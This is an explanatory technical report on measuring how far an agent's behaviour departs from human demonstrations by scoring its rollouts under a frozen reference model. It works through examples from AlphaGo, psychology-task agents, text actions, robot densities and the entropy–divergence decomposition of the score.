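# Measuring how far a policy departs from its demonstrations by the likelihood a generative model gives its behaviour

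## What is being measured, and with what

An agent that has learned from recordings of people does not always keep behaving like them. One way to measure the difference is to fit a generative model to the same recordings, freeze it, and compute the probability it assigns to the agent's behaviour. Researchers have applied such scores to game-playing programs, language models, robots and simulated participants in psychology experiments. They often take a low score as a sign that the agent is doing something the recordings did not contain.

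The best-known figure of this kind is 1 in 10,000, the chance Google gave of a human playing move 37 in the second game of Go between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. Google gave the figure in its account after the five-game match, held in Seoul in March 2016, in which DeepMind's program beat Lee, winner of 18 world titles, 4–1. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing one, on the fifth line from the edge of the board. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) reprints the recollection of David Silver, who was in Seoul with DeepMind's team, that players learn to use the shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line and that some thought the operator had made a mistake.

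AlphaGo's published design shows where such a number can come from. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that had beaten the European champion Fan Hui five months earlier. Its developers trained a neural network on 30 million positions from an online Go server, adjusting it to give a higher probability to the move the human had played. On positions held back from training, the network predicted the human move 57.0% of the time. In Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, Fan Hui attributes the one-in-ten-thousand figure to AlphaGo's calculations, and a network of this type is the obvious source.

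The figure is a model's estimate that players like those on the server would very seldom choose this move, and it does not show that the move was good. AlphaGo chose its moves by a search that gave each candidate its estimated value plus a bonus proportional to the human-model probability. A move at 1 in 10,000 gets almost no bonus, so only a high estimated value can have put this one first. This fits Fan Hui's reading of the match data, quoted in *Learning to Play* (2026), that AlphaGo had predicted a different move and switched to 37 only after Lee's reply at move 36. A move can be improbable under the human model without any skill behind it. With 36 stones on a board of 361 points, a player who chose at random would land on that point about once in 325 tries, some thirty times as often as the human model predicts.

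The figure also doesn't put the move out of human reach. Google gave the same 1 in 10,000 for Lee's own move 78 in the fourth game, which won it for him. If every position offered one move of that probability, players would have chosen such a move about 3,000 times in a record of 30 million positions. The figure's precision is also doubtful, because the network's 57% accuracy measures how often its first guess is right, which is little evidence of whether a rare move's probability should be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. People also picked this move out afterwards because it was striking. Silver adds that the idea is now part of Go knowledge, so a model fitted to later games would presumably give the move a higher probability.

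### The terms

A *policy* is a rule, usually a neural network, that assigns a probability to each possible action based on what has happened so far. At a corridor junction, a delivery robot's policy might be to turn left with probability 0.7, turn right with probability 0.2 and wait with probability 0.1. *Demonstrations* are recorded behaviour from which a policy or a model learns, such as 500 recordings of people steering that robot by remote control. A *rollout*, or trajectory, is a record of everything the policy observed and did in one run. In one rollout, the robot might reach the junction, turn left, meet a closed door and wait.

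A *sequence model*, such as a language model, takes a series of items and assigns a probability to each candidate for the next one. After "the kettle is", a language model might give "boiling" a probability of 0.3 and "purple" 0.0001. The *reference model*, also called the prior, is a sequence model fitted to demonstrations, then frozen and used for scoring.

Probabilities along a rollout multiply and soon become tiny, so researchers work with their logarithms, which add. If the reference model gives a rollout's three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the product is 0.025, and the natural logarithms (−0.69, −0.69 and −2.30) sum to −3.69. This *log-probability* is measured in *nats*, and lowering it by one nat makes the probability about 2.7 times smaller. Move 37, with a probability of 1 in 10,000, has a log-probability of −9.2 nats, compared with −5.8 for a random choice among 325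 points.

The average log-probability of the three actions is −1.23 nats per decision. From here on, *score* means an average of this kind. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the negative score, here about 3.4, so a higher perplexity means a lower likelihood. A perplexity of 3.4 means that the actions were, on average, as hard for the model to predict as a fair draw among 3.4 options.

The question is how far a policy's behaviour has moved from its demonstrations. The policy starts as an approximate copy of them. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error on a reward, may then push it towards whatever earns reward. Its users may also put it in a setting that the demonstrators never faced, or its own mistakes may lead it into one. AlphaGo's designers deliberately used reinforcement learning to change a policy. They copied the network trained on human games, had the copy play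 against earlier versions of itself, and adjusted it towards winning. The result won more than 80% of its games against the original. That win rate measures the gain in strength, but not how differently the new network played.

### Two directions of scoring

There are two ways to compare a policy with demonstrations by means of likelihood, and they answer different questions.

The older approach measures how well the policy predicts the demonstrations. Engineers call the result validation loss, which is the average negative log-probability that the policy assigns to the actions in recordings held back from training. Psychologists evaluate models of human choice in the same way. Centaur, a large language model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, takes as input a transcript of everything a participant has seen and done so far, and its score is the probability it assigns to the participant's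 next response.

This report covers the opposite direction, in which a frozen model of the demonstrations assigns probabilities to the policy's own rollouts. Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) do this in *MINI-PSYCH-AGENT*. They turned 25 psychological tasks into interactive environments, trained a small recurrent network on human data for each task, and used those networks to score the choices of language-model agents.

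The two directions can give very different results. Suppose demonstrators turn left at a junction half the time and right the other half, while a policy always turns left. If the demonstrations are scored under the policy, it gets the worst possible score because it gives every right turn a probability of zero. If the policy's behaviour is scored under a model of the demonstrators, each left turn gets a probability of 0.5, or a log-likelihood of −0.69 nats, which doesn't reveal that the policy never turns right.

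The reverse case matters more in practice. Suppose a policy matches the demonstrators exactly, except that at every step it has a 2% chance of driving into the wall, which no demonstrator ever does. Its validation loss is only 0.02 nats per decision higher than that of an exact match, a difference that is easy to miss. Over 100 decisions, though, it has an 87% chance of hitting the wall at least once. The loss rises so little because the held-out recordings never contain the bad action, so it reflects only the slightly lower probability the policy gives to the good ones.

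Validation also doesn't show what happens after the mistake. At each step the test returns the policy to a history that a human produced, so the policy never has to recover from its own errors. Cao and colleagues make this objection to replaying human experiments to language models. A transcript may present option A as the model's previous choice when the model would almost certainly have chosen B, so its next answer responds to a history it would rarely have produced.

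They also measured how much the source of the history matters. Two language models went through four tasks under two conditions. In one, the agent's choices took effect. In the other, the task followed a trajectory sampled beforehand from the human-fitted network, whatever the agent proposed. Proposals differed from the imposed actions on 43% to 53% of decisions, depending on the agent's memory design. Part of that is ordinary randomness, since two people given the same task also choose differently. But the differences also changed what the agent faced later. In a two-stage planning task, the second-stage options differed between matched runs in 66.6% of rounds. The memory design that ranked first differed between the two conditions in four of the eight combinations of task and model.

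### Base models as models of demonstrations

When developers train a language model further by reinforcement learning, the usual reference is the *base model*, the network after pre-training on a large body of text and before any reward. Like AlphaGo's human-trained network, the base model learned to predict recorded human decisions. Here the record is text that people wrote, and each decision is a token (a word or a piece of one). Pre-training raises the probability of each token given the tokens before it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) use base models as the reference in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They ask whether training on automatically checkable problems gives a model reasoning that its base lacked, as reinforcement learning found new strategies in Go. Perplexity is one of the measures they use.

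The comparison is loose in several ways, because most text on the internet is not a demonstration of the model's task. Its writers were not answering the model's prompt, and nobody picked them for being good at it. The human-fitted networks of Cao and colleagues are much closer to what "demonstration" usually means, since each learned from people doing the same task that the agent later does, with more than 500 participants per task.

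Format is another difficulty. Yue and colleagues left worked examples out of their prompts to keep the comparison fair, and report that base models then often produce unformatted or nonsensical responses. A correctly formatted solution may therefore be improbable under the base model partly because of its layout, with the mathematics contributing little.

The reference is not always a base model. Yue and colleagues began from pretrained models for mathematics, but for code and images they followed common practice and compared against models that had already had further training. One coding comparison starts from a distilled model, trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, which had itself been through reinforcement learning. Low likelihood under such a reference marks a departure from a mixture of human text and machine reasoning, so it would be wrong to report it as a departure from human behaviour.

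### Three readings of a low score

When people find that a policy's behaviour is improbable under the reference model, they tend to conclude that there has been a distribution shift, that the behaviour is new, or that the policy has generalised. They often switch between these conclusions.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations or actions that a system meets or produces and those in its training data. It concerns how often things occur, so it can happen without any new action. Libratus, a poker program that defeated top professionals in 2017, would sometimes bet around 10,000 dollars into a pot of one or two hundred. Its lead developer, Noam Brown, recalls in the collection by Dharna and colleagues that bad players had always made huge bets for no reason, and that strong players avoided them partly because of that association. Libratus made such bets much more often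 and in better-chosen spots. A model fitted to professionals' hands would have given such a bet a very low likelihood, and a model fitted to everybody's hands a somewhat higher one.

*New behaviour* is an action, or a sequence of actions, that the demonstrators did not produce. Taken literally, this definition is too easy to satisfy in any long task. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) found that 99% of opening sequences in its Go records were historically unique by move 21. The position AlphaGo faced at move 37 was therefore almost certainly new, even if the moves leading to it were ordinary. Move 37 startled professionals because it was a type of move that players had learned to avoid. A claim that a behaviour is new therefore needs to specify the level of description, and some standards are much stricter. In *From games to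 biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) counts move 37 as going beyond the mimicry of human experts, but reserves true invention for a system that could create a game as deep as Go.

*Generalisation* is competent behaviour in situations that the demonstrations did not cover. Identifying it requires a measure of success, such as a won game or a passed test, which likelihood does not provide. Behaviour that generalises can still score high, as it did whenever AlphaGo's first network picked the human move in a position that was not in its training data. Incompetent behaviour can also score low. Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, says of Go in the Google Arts & Culture piece that anyone can produce an original move by playing at random, but a creative move must also be effective.

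*Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) builds that second condition into one of its measures of how counter-intuitive a position is. It computes how far a deep search by the chess program AlphaZero raises the probability of the program's preferred move above its first estimate. An initially improbable move that the search also rejects adds nothing to this measure. The first estimate comes from a network that learned by playing against itself, so a large gap marks a move that AlphaZero initially underrated, which may or may not surprise a person.

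## How a rollout is scored

One example is MindGym, a suite of psychology tasks built by Cao and colleagues. In its Iowa gambling task, a participant draws 100 cards from four decks with different patterns of gains and losses. In its ultimatum game, the participant accepts or rejects 20 offers to divide 100 points. The human data come from earlier experiments. Three language models, each with five memory designs and five random seeds, attempted all 25 tasks. Of the 1,875 planned runs, 1,812 reached the end.

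### Fitting and checking the reference model

For each task, Cao and colleagues split the human records into roughly 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, and kept all records from one participant or session in the same part. Splitting by individual decision would put some of a player's draws in the training data and others in the test data. Because people have habits, the network could then do well by recognising the player, and the test would overstate how well it predicts a new person. The same reasoning favours splitting robot demonstrations by operator or site, and text by source.

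Each MindGym network learns to predict a participant's next action, as AlphaGo's human-trained network did. It processes the participant's record in order, and each step continues from the person's real response regardless of what the network predicted, a method called teacher forcing.

Each network uses a gated recurrent unit, a standard component that condenses the history so far into 24 to 96 numbers, depending on the task. The network's input is a symbolic code rather than the text given to the language models. For N-back, a memory task in which people judge whether a letter matches the one shown N places earlier, the code covers the letters, the value of N, the block and the earlier responses. Anything the code omits, such as response time, cannot affect the score.

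The validation data are used to choose which version of a network to keep, and the test data to measure how good it is. In all 23 tasks whose answers come from a fixed list, the networks' top predictions for the test participants were right more often than random guesses, by an average of 37.6 percentage points. But chance is a low bar, and accuracy depends only on the top prediction, whereas the score uses the probabilities. Comparing the networks' likelihoods with those of simpler statistical models fitted to the same data is more informative. Cao and colleagues report this comparison for 18 of the 23 tasks, and the network gave the test responses a higher likelihood in 17. The exception is a task in which people pay to uncover payoffs before choosing a gamble. There the network's average negative log-probability was 0.67 nats per response, against 0.59 for a set of decision trees.

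The amount of data also varies a good deal. The network for the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a colour word, had 91 participants or sessions for training and 11 for testing, well short of the study's threshold of 500 participants.

A stricter check is to let the reference network act on its own. In a task where people pump up a balloon for points and lose them if it bursts, participants attempted an average of 36.7 pumps per balloon, and the network's runs had a median of 37.4. Cao and colleagues compared 14 such features across three tasks, and for every feature the human average fell within the range of the network's runs. This kind of check can catch errors like the robot's occasional turn into the wall, but it doesn't directly test the network on histories that only a language model would produce.

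After these checks, the network's weights stay fixed. If the network kept training on the policy's rollouts, it would learn to model the policy's behaviour along with the demonstrations, and the score would rise even if that behaviour stayed the same.

### Running the policy

In a MindGym run, the language model receives the instructions and the current observation and returns the number of an action. The program executes the action if it is legal and otherwise ends the run, so the data contain no substitute actions. The reference network receives the same history in its symbolic code and gives a probability to each legal action. The researchers record the probability of the action the language model took before adding that action to the history, because otherwise the network would be predicting something it had already received.

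The reference network always receives the agent's own history, but the agent may not have had access to all of it. In one of the five memory designs, the language model receives nothing from earlier rounds. The score therefore compares that agent's choices with those of people who could remember the earlier rounds.

### Environment terms and action terms

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a sequence is the probability of its first item, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. For a rollout with two decisions, where o stands for an observation and a for an action, this gives:

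P(o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂) = P(o₁) × P(a₁ | o₁) × P(o₂ | o₁, a₁) × P(a₂ | o₁, a₁, o₂)

The vertical bar means "given". The factors for o₁ and o₂ depend on the environment, and those for a₁ and a₂ depend on whoever chooses the actions. Each further step adds one factor of each kind. The full product is therefore the environment factors multiplied by the action factors, and the reference model supplies the action factors.

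Researchers usually keep only the action terms, partly because the environment terms measure luck. Suppose an agent draws from deck B, takes a loss that occurs one time in ten, and switches to deck C. If the reference model gives the draw a probability of 0.4 and the switch a probability of 0.5, the action terms multiply to 0.2. Including the loss would reduce the product to 0.02, lowering the log-likelihood by 2.3 nats, although the agent did nothing unusual. The environment terms are also often unknown outside a simulator, because nobody can write down the probability of a robot's next camera image.

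The environment terms don't affect a comparison of two policies in the same environment, because they cancel when one policy's probability for a trajectory is divided by the other's. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compares language-model agents in this way, using the probabilities they give to shared trajectories.

Without these terms, the product of action terms is not the probability of the rollout, as Cao and colleagues point out, and two rollouts with the same score may differ greatly in how often they would occur. Luck still affects the score indirectly, because each outcome becomes part of the history on which the next action's probability depends. For example, a switch of decks is more likely after a loss.

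The reference model should not be conditioned on the complete record of observations when it scores the actions, because later observations can reveal which actions were taken. Suppose the model gives the left-hand door a probability of 0.02, and only that door leads to a red room. If the model is also conditioned on the next observation, which is a red room, it must give the left-hand door a probability of 1. The least likely choice in the rollout would then add nothing to the policy's measured departure from the demonstrations.

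Both calculations are valid ways to split the same total, and *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (2017) presents both. In the causal split, each action depends only on what came before it. In the other, which follows from Bayes' rule, the actions depend on the whole series of observations, and a separate factor gives the probability of those observations with the actions averaged out. In the example, the causal split is 0.02 for the door times 1 for the room, and the other split is 0.02 for the room times 1 for the door. The score leaves out the observation factor, so under the second split it omits the 0.02. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) credits the formal definition of causally conditioned probability to Kramer (1998).

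The distinction disappears when actions do not affect what comes next. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) derives this for experiments with independent trials, where conditioning on the whole series reduces to a product of one action probability per trial. A fixed list of ultimatum offers would qualify if the record omits any feedback that reveals the participant's answer.

### A worked example

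Suppose a rollout has four decisions, and the reference model gives the actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.02 and 0.7.

| Decision | Probability | Log-probability (nats) | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.51 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 13% |
| 3 | 0.02 | −3.91 | 71% |
| 4 | 0.7 | −0.36 | 7% |

The product is 0.0042 and the log-probabilities sum to −5.47 nats. Dividing the sum by four gives a score of −1.37 nats per decision, or a perplexity of 3.93. One action accounts for 71% of the sum, and the other three alone would score −0.52 nats per decision, with a perplexity of 1.68. The average describes none of the four decisions well, so it helps to look at the separate log-probabilities too.

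The third action's probability affects the score most, and it is also the one the reference model is least likely to estimate accurately, because rare actions leave few examples to learn from. If the model had given that action 0.002 instead of 0.02, the score would have been −1.94. A probability of zero would make the score minus infinity, so MindGym sets a floor of one in a trillion. The floor determines how much an action counts when the reference model rules it out. At one in a trillion, a single action can lower the total by at most 27.6 nats, which lowers the average of a 100-decision run by 0.28. A floor of one in a million would halve both figures.

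### Reference points

A score of −1.37 would be poor in a task with two options but respectable in one with twenty. Subtracting the log-probability of a uniform guess is a simple way to adjust for the number of options. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) describes a reward of this kind for agents built on vision-language models. With four actions, the reward cannot exceed +1.39, but it has no lower limit, and an action with a probability of 0.001 scores −5.52. According to the paper, this lopsided range makes the reward hard to weight against others.

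Cao and colleagues use two reference points and call the result completeness:

completeness = (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Completeness is 0 for random choice and 1 for the average score of held-out participants. If the random score in the worked example is −1.6 and the human score is −0.9, the rollout's completeness is 0.23 / 0.70, or 0.33. If the third probability were 0.002, completeness would be −0.49, which is worse than random.

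To calculate the random score, the researchers average the log-probabilities that the reference model gives to all the legal actions at each decision the agent reaches. If there are two legal actions and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is −1.20. This is well below the score for a uniform guess, which is the logarithm of one over the number of options, or −0.69 here, because a random chooser takes the less likely action half the time. The random score sets the zero point, so two agents that reach different situations in the same task have different zero points. The human score comes from people's decisions on their own histories.

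The length of the scale differs between tasks. Cao and colleagues scored a random chooser and a sample from the human model on the same histories, and found a gap of 1.43 nats between them in the Iowa task and 0.46 in a social-learning task. An improvement of 0.1 nats would raise the score by 0.07 on a scale as long as the Iowa gap, and by 0.22 on one as long as the social-learning gap. A policy can score above 1 if it keeps making the most common human choice.

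A threshold may be more useful than a scale for triggering an alarm. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) fit models to data from successful robot rollouts and score how strange a new rollout is at each moment. They then use a further set of successful rollouts to set an upper limit on the score for each moment. Under mild statistical conditions, a new successful rollout stays below the limit from start to finish with a probability the user chooses, such as 95%.

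### Actions made of text

A language-model agent's action is usually a string of tokens, such as a command typed into a terminal. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, keep the trained agent's history fixed and score each action by summing the log-probabilities the frozen base model gives its tokens, each conditioned on the history and the tokens before it. They also compute a log-likelihood ratio for each trajectory by subtracting the base model's log-probability of each complete response from the trained model's and summing over turns. Unlike the action score, this ratio includes any reasoning the model wrote before acting.

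Summing log-likelihood over tokens can give a very different impression from averaging it. A 40-token command at −0.3 nats per token and a three-token command at −4 both total −12, but the first command's tokens are much more predictable on average. Zhu and colleagues report average negative log-likelihoods of 10 to 12 nats on a benchmark of terminal tasks. They describe these as per-token figures, though their formula is a sum. At 12 nats per token, the base model would predict no better than a random guess among 160,000 tokens, so the figures are more plausibly totals per action.

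Several token sequences can also decode to the same action, and Fujikawa and colleagues define the action's probability as the sum of the sequences' probabilities. If a model gives an action probability 0.3 with a leading space and 0.2 without one, the action's probability is 0.5. Scoring only the more likely version would understate the action's log-probability by 0.51 nats.

Their definition also excludes tokens that the environment's action format forbids and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1. The effect can be large for a base model that seldom writes well-formed commands. Suppose every command is a single token, and the model gives valid commands 1% of its probability, with half of that 1% on the command the agent used. The raw log-probability is −5.3 nats and the rescaled one is −0.69, so format accounts for 4.6 of the 5.3 nats. When Fujikawa and colleagues compared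 100 models, the restriction barely changed the models' relative positions, but they had already subtracted each model's average log-likelihood. Without that subtraction, format can still distort the comparison.

When the agent writes out its reasoning, the sum can't be computed in full, because very many chains of reasoning can end in the same action. In practice, it is easier to condition on the one chain the agent wrote. But if that chain ends by announcing the action, the reference model will assign the action a probability close to 1, much as it did with the door and the red room. The score then needs to include the reasoning tokens, so it also measures how likely the reasoning is under the reference model.

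### Continuous actions

A robot's action is often a list of numbers, such as how far to move a gripper along each axis. Any exact value has a probability of zero, so the reference model gives a *density* instead. Density is probability per unit of length, so its value depends on the unit. Suppose the model predicts a movement with a bell curve whose standard deviation is one centimetre. The density at the centre of the curve is 39.9 per metre, or 0.0399 per millimetre, and the natural logarithms of these values are 3.7 and −3.2. Switching from metres to millimetres therefore lowers the score by 6.9 nats, the logarithm of 1,000, with no change in the model or the movement.

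The shift applies to every action dimension measured in units of length, so the log-density of an action with three such dimensions shifts by 20.7 nats. Many robot policies predict a chunk of successive commands at once, which multiplies the shift. A chunk of sixteen commands with three lengths each would shift by 332 nats. Positive log-densities are also common, and perplexity can no longer be interpreted as a number of equally likely options.

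The shift cancels when researchers compare two policies in the same units, and also on a scale like completeness, where it appears in every term. It cancels only if the new units stretch all values equally. *PrT-Flow* (Sun and Tan, 2026) uses the general rule that expanding a region lowers the density there and contracting it raises the density. Its robot policy ends by squeezing each number into the range from −1 to 1. The squeeze adds nothing to the log-density of an action at 0 and 3.9 nats at 0.99, so a change of coordinates can reverse which of two actions counts as more likely.

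Some studies avoid densities. For the two MindGym tasks in which every scored answer is a number on a scale, Cao and colleagues report the average distance between the agent's answer and the network's prediction. Elsewhere they divide a range from 0% to 100% into 21 levels and treat these as separate options. Each level then has an ordinary probability, but the result depends on how fine the levels are. Splitting each level into two equally likely halves would lower the log-likelihood by 0.69 nats per answer.

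### Diffusion and flow models

Many robot policies and image generators do not give a likelihood directly. A *flow model* starts from random noise and moves it along a learned velocity field until it becomes an action or an image. *Diffusion models* are close relatives that learn to remove noise step by step. Such a model produces samples easily, but the density of a given action takes a separate calculation, which Ai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models*, set out. The flow runs backwards from the action to the noise it would have come from, and the log-density is:

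log p(action) = log p(noise) − total divergence along the path

*Divergence* is the rate at which the flow moves neighbouring points apart. If the flow doubles the distance between them in one dimension, the density halves and the log-density falls by 0.69.

The total has to come from many small steps. Ai and colleagues say that one likelihood usually takes 100 to 1,000 evaluations of the network, and report that ten or fewer give very inaccurate results. Calculating the divergence exactly at a single step takes as many backward passes through the network as the action has dimensions, according to *Mean Flow Policy Optimization* (2026). For this reason, *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) averages several runs of an unbiased random estimate. The score of a fixed action can therefore differ slightly each time it is calculated.

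With a diffusion model, the score also depends on which likelihood is used. Song, Murray and colleagues (2021) explain in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* that one trained network defines two distributions, one for each way of sampling. If sampling is deterministic, a numerical solver can calculate the likelihood. If sampling adds fresh noise along the way, only a lower bound is available, so a low value may reflect a loose bound rather than an unlikely rollout. The two distributions would be identical if the network had learned its target perfectly, but trained networks only approximate it.

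Another mismatch arises because real policies take a limited number of steps, so their actions may not follow the distribution of the ideal continuous flow. Sun and Tan build a policy in which every step is reversible and how much it stretches space is easy to calculate, so the calculated density is that of the sampler the robot uses. On a simple lifting task, this policy succeeded 96% of the time, as often as a diffusion policy without these constraints.

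Other shortcuts are less exact. Ai and colleagues train a network to predict the accumulated divergence over long stretches of the path, which reduces computation about a hundredfold. *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026) replaces differences in log-likelihood with differences in the model's training loss. *π_RL* (2025) calculates the likelihood of the entire path from noise to action, which differs from the likelihood of the action because many paths can end in the same action. The last two methods are used to train policies, where only the change between two versions of a policy matters, and their output would probably be an unreliable measure of how far a rollout is from the demonstrations.

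Xu and colleagues deliberately leave the divergence term out of the likelihood calculation. Their flow model maps a robot's observation back to noise, and they use the squared distance between the result and the centre of the noise distribution as the score. This takes little compute and avoids an integral that is hard to estimate in high dimensions, but it measures likelihood in the noise space rather than the likelihood of the observation.

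### Scoring what is seen

When the demonstrations are videos, there may be no record of actions. Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, train a model on videos of expert behaviour, score each new frame by its likelihood given the frames before it, and use the score as a reward. In the factorisation, the probability of a frame combines the expert's probability of taking each possible action with the environment's response to that action, so the score also depends on luck and scenery.

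In the expert videos of the Atari game Pong, the opponent's score was always zero. When a learning agent conceded a point, the scoreboard showed a score that was absent from the video model's training videos, and the agent's play tended to become erratic. Escontrela and colleagues made play more stable by masking the scoreboard. On a set of robot-arm tasks, the model gave high likelihood to videos in which nothing moved, probably because neighbouring frames in the demonstrations were almost identical. Agents trained with that likelihood as their reward rarely moved, though using only every fourth frame helped.

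The score is also approximate. The system compresses each frame into 64 or 256 discrete codes and scores those codes, because summing over all the codes that could represent a frame is infeasible. It also uses only a limited number of recent frames, so an action sequence that is unusual only because of something much earlier may score as normal.

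## How the score mixes randomness with distance from the demonstrations

A policy can score badly because it takes actions the demonstrators avoided, or because its choices are hard to predict, as people's often are. It can also score well by always taking the most common human action, which real people seldom do. An exact identity separates the effect of randomness from the effect of distance from the demonstrations.

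### The identity

Take one decision, with the history before it fixed. Write π(a) for the probability that the policy gives to action a, and p(a) for the probability that the reference model gives it. For every action:

log p(a) = log π(a) − log [π(a) / p(a)]

Now average both sides over the actions the policy takes, so that an action it takes 70% of the time has a weight of 0.7. The average of log π(a) is minus the policy's *entropy*, which measures how unpredictable its choice is. Entropy is 0 for a policy that always does the same thing and 1.10 nats for an even choice among three options. The average of the log-ratio is the *KL divergence* of the policy from the reference model, which is 0 if the two give the same probabilities and positive otherwise. Therefore:

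average of log p(a) = −entropy − KL divergence

Because the environment's factors cancel, the divergence between the policy's and the reference model's distributions over whole trajectories is the sum of the divergences at the separate decisions, averaged over the histories the policy reaches. For rollouts of a fixed length, Cao and colleagues divide by the number of decisions and obtain:

expected score = −(entropy per decision) − (KL divergence per decision)

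This identity holds for the average score over many rollouts, and the scores of single rollouts vary around that average. *ConvergeFlow* (2026) gives the same identity per token for generated text.

The entropy term is harmless when a model predicts recordings, because it is the entropy of the recordings and so is the same for every model under test. A better score then always means a smaller divergence. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) point out that this guarantee is lost when the roles are reversed, because the entropy is then that of the policy. They also prove that no policy scores higher than one that always produces the reference model's most likely sequence. That policy outscores an exact copy of the reference model unless the reference model is uniform.

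### A worked example

Suppose the reference model gives three options probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at every decision.

| Policy | Entropy | KL divergence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples from the reference model | 0.80 | 0 | −0.80 |
| Always takes the first option | 0 | 0.36 | −0.36 |
| Chooses uniformly | 1.10 | 0.32 | −1.42 |
| Always takes the third option | 0 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

The policy that always takes the first option scores highest, above an exact copy of the demonstrators. The uniform policy scores more than a nat lower, although it diverges slightly less from the demonstrators than the policy that always takes the first option.

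A policy can raise its score without becoming fully predictable. If the exact copy always takes the first option on a random half of its decisions and chooses as before on the rest, its probabilities become 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. Its score rises from −0.80 to −0.58, even though its divergence also rises, from 0 to 0.06.

The score sets limits on the divergence. With a fixed list of options, entropy lies between 0 and the logarithm of their number, so a score of −1.42 with three options means a divergence between 0.32 and 1.42 nats. A score very close to zero therefore guarantees a small divergence, but most scores leave a wide range. With continuous actions, the upper limit on the divergence no longer holds, because entropy calculated from densities can be negative. Changing the units of the actions still leaves the divergence the same, because it shifts the average log-density and the entropy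 by equal and opposite amounts.

Divergence in this direction is an average over what the policy does, so it is not very sensitive to what the policy has stopped doing. The penalty for dropping a whole class of outputs is small, though Franca and Tong write that there is none. Suppose a policy reproduces 90% of the demonstrators' strategies in the right proportions and never uses the rest. Its divergence is −log 0.9, or 0.105 nats for the whole rollout, which is about 0.001 nats per decision if the rollout has 100 decisions.

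### What memory did to the score

On human data, MindGym's simplest test policies show the same pattern as the worked example. Averaged over 20 tasks, held-out participants scored −0.438. The best policy that always repeats one action scored −0.297 and matched or beat the participants in 17 tasks. A uniformly random policy scored −1.151, although its divergence of 0.302 was almost equal to the single-action policy's 0.297. A policy that always takes the reference network's most probable action scored −0.130 and beat the participants in all 20 tasks.

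In their main experiment, Cao and colleagues compared an agent that received nothing from earlier rounds with agents that received the full history, the last six records, the six records most similar to the current situation, or summaries of past events. Averaged over these four memory designs, three language models and 23 tasks, memory raised the score by 0.168 nats per decision (95% confidence interval 0.096 to 0.246). On its own, this looks like evidence that memory makes the agents more human-like.

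The researchers could recover action probabilities and split the gain for two of the models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash, in 20 tasks. The table shows the change relative to the agent without memory, in nats per decision.

| Memory design | DeepSeek: score | DeepSeek: entropy | DeepSeek: divergence | Qwen: score | Qwen: entropy | Qwen: divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | +0.228 | −0.174 | −0.054 | +0.158 | −0.127 | −0.031 |
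| Last six records | +0.159 | −0.150 | −0.008 | +0.117 | −0.099 | −0.018 |
| Six most similar records | +0.143 | −0.183 | +0.040 | +0.095 | −0.115 | +0.020 |
| Event summaries | +0.207 | −0.192 | −0.014 | +0.137 | −0.110 | −0.028 |

Lower entropy accounted for 76% to 95% of the gain under three of the designs. Under the fourth, which retrieves the six most similar records, the estimated divergence rose while the score improved.

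None of the eight changes in divergence is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The smallest adjusted p-value is 0.08, for DeepSeek with its full history. The evidence that memory made these agents more predictable is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it brought their behaviour closer to people's.

The divergence was more useful than the score for choosing between memory designs. Supplying the last six records takes the same amount of prompt as supplying the six most similar ones. The two designs' scores differed by only 0.015 nats for DeepSeek and 0.023 for Qwen, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Their divergences differed by 0.048 and 0.038 in favour of the last six records, and both confidence intervals exclude zero.

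### High scores from repetition

In the N-back task, most letters do not match, so people mostly answer "non-match". A policy that always answers "non-match" scores −0.249, while held-out participants score −0.458. The policy's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on matches and on non-matches, is 50%, which is chance. GPT-5.6 Luna without memory came close to this policy, answering "non-match" on 96.3% of trials and scoring −0.365. With its full history, it began to do the task. Its balanced accuracy rose from 49.7% to 77.5%, but its score fell to −0.472.

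DeepSeek's results on the same task show the opposite failure, a large change in behaviour that barely moves the score. When the model had its full history instead of no memory, its score rose only from −0.486 to −0.467, while its estimated divergence fell from 0.265 to 0.042. Its choices became less predictable but much closer to the human pattern, and the effects of these two changes on the score nearly cancelled.

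In the two-stage planning task, a player picks one of three doors, then one of three more, and receives resources whose prices change from round to round. GPT-5.6 Luna with its full history reached a completeness of 1.249, well above the human average of 1. It also repeated its previous first door on 95.8% of transitions between training rounds. When Cao and colleagues had the reference network play the same scenarios, it repeated the first door 49.5% of the time on average, with 95% of simulated experiments between 39.0% and 62.6%. Several agents repeated their first door after a rewarded round 81% to 99% of the time even when the goal had since been reversed, compared with 25% for participants.

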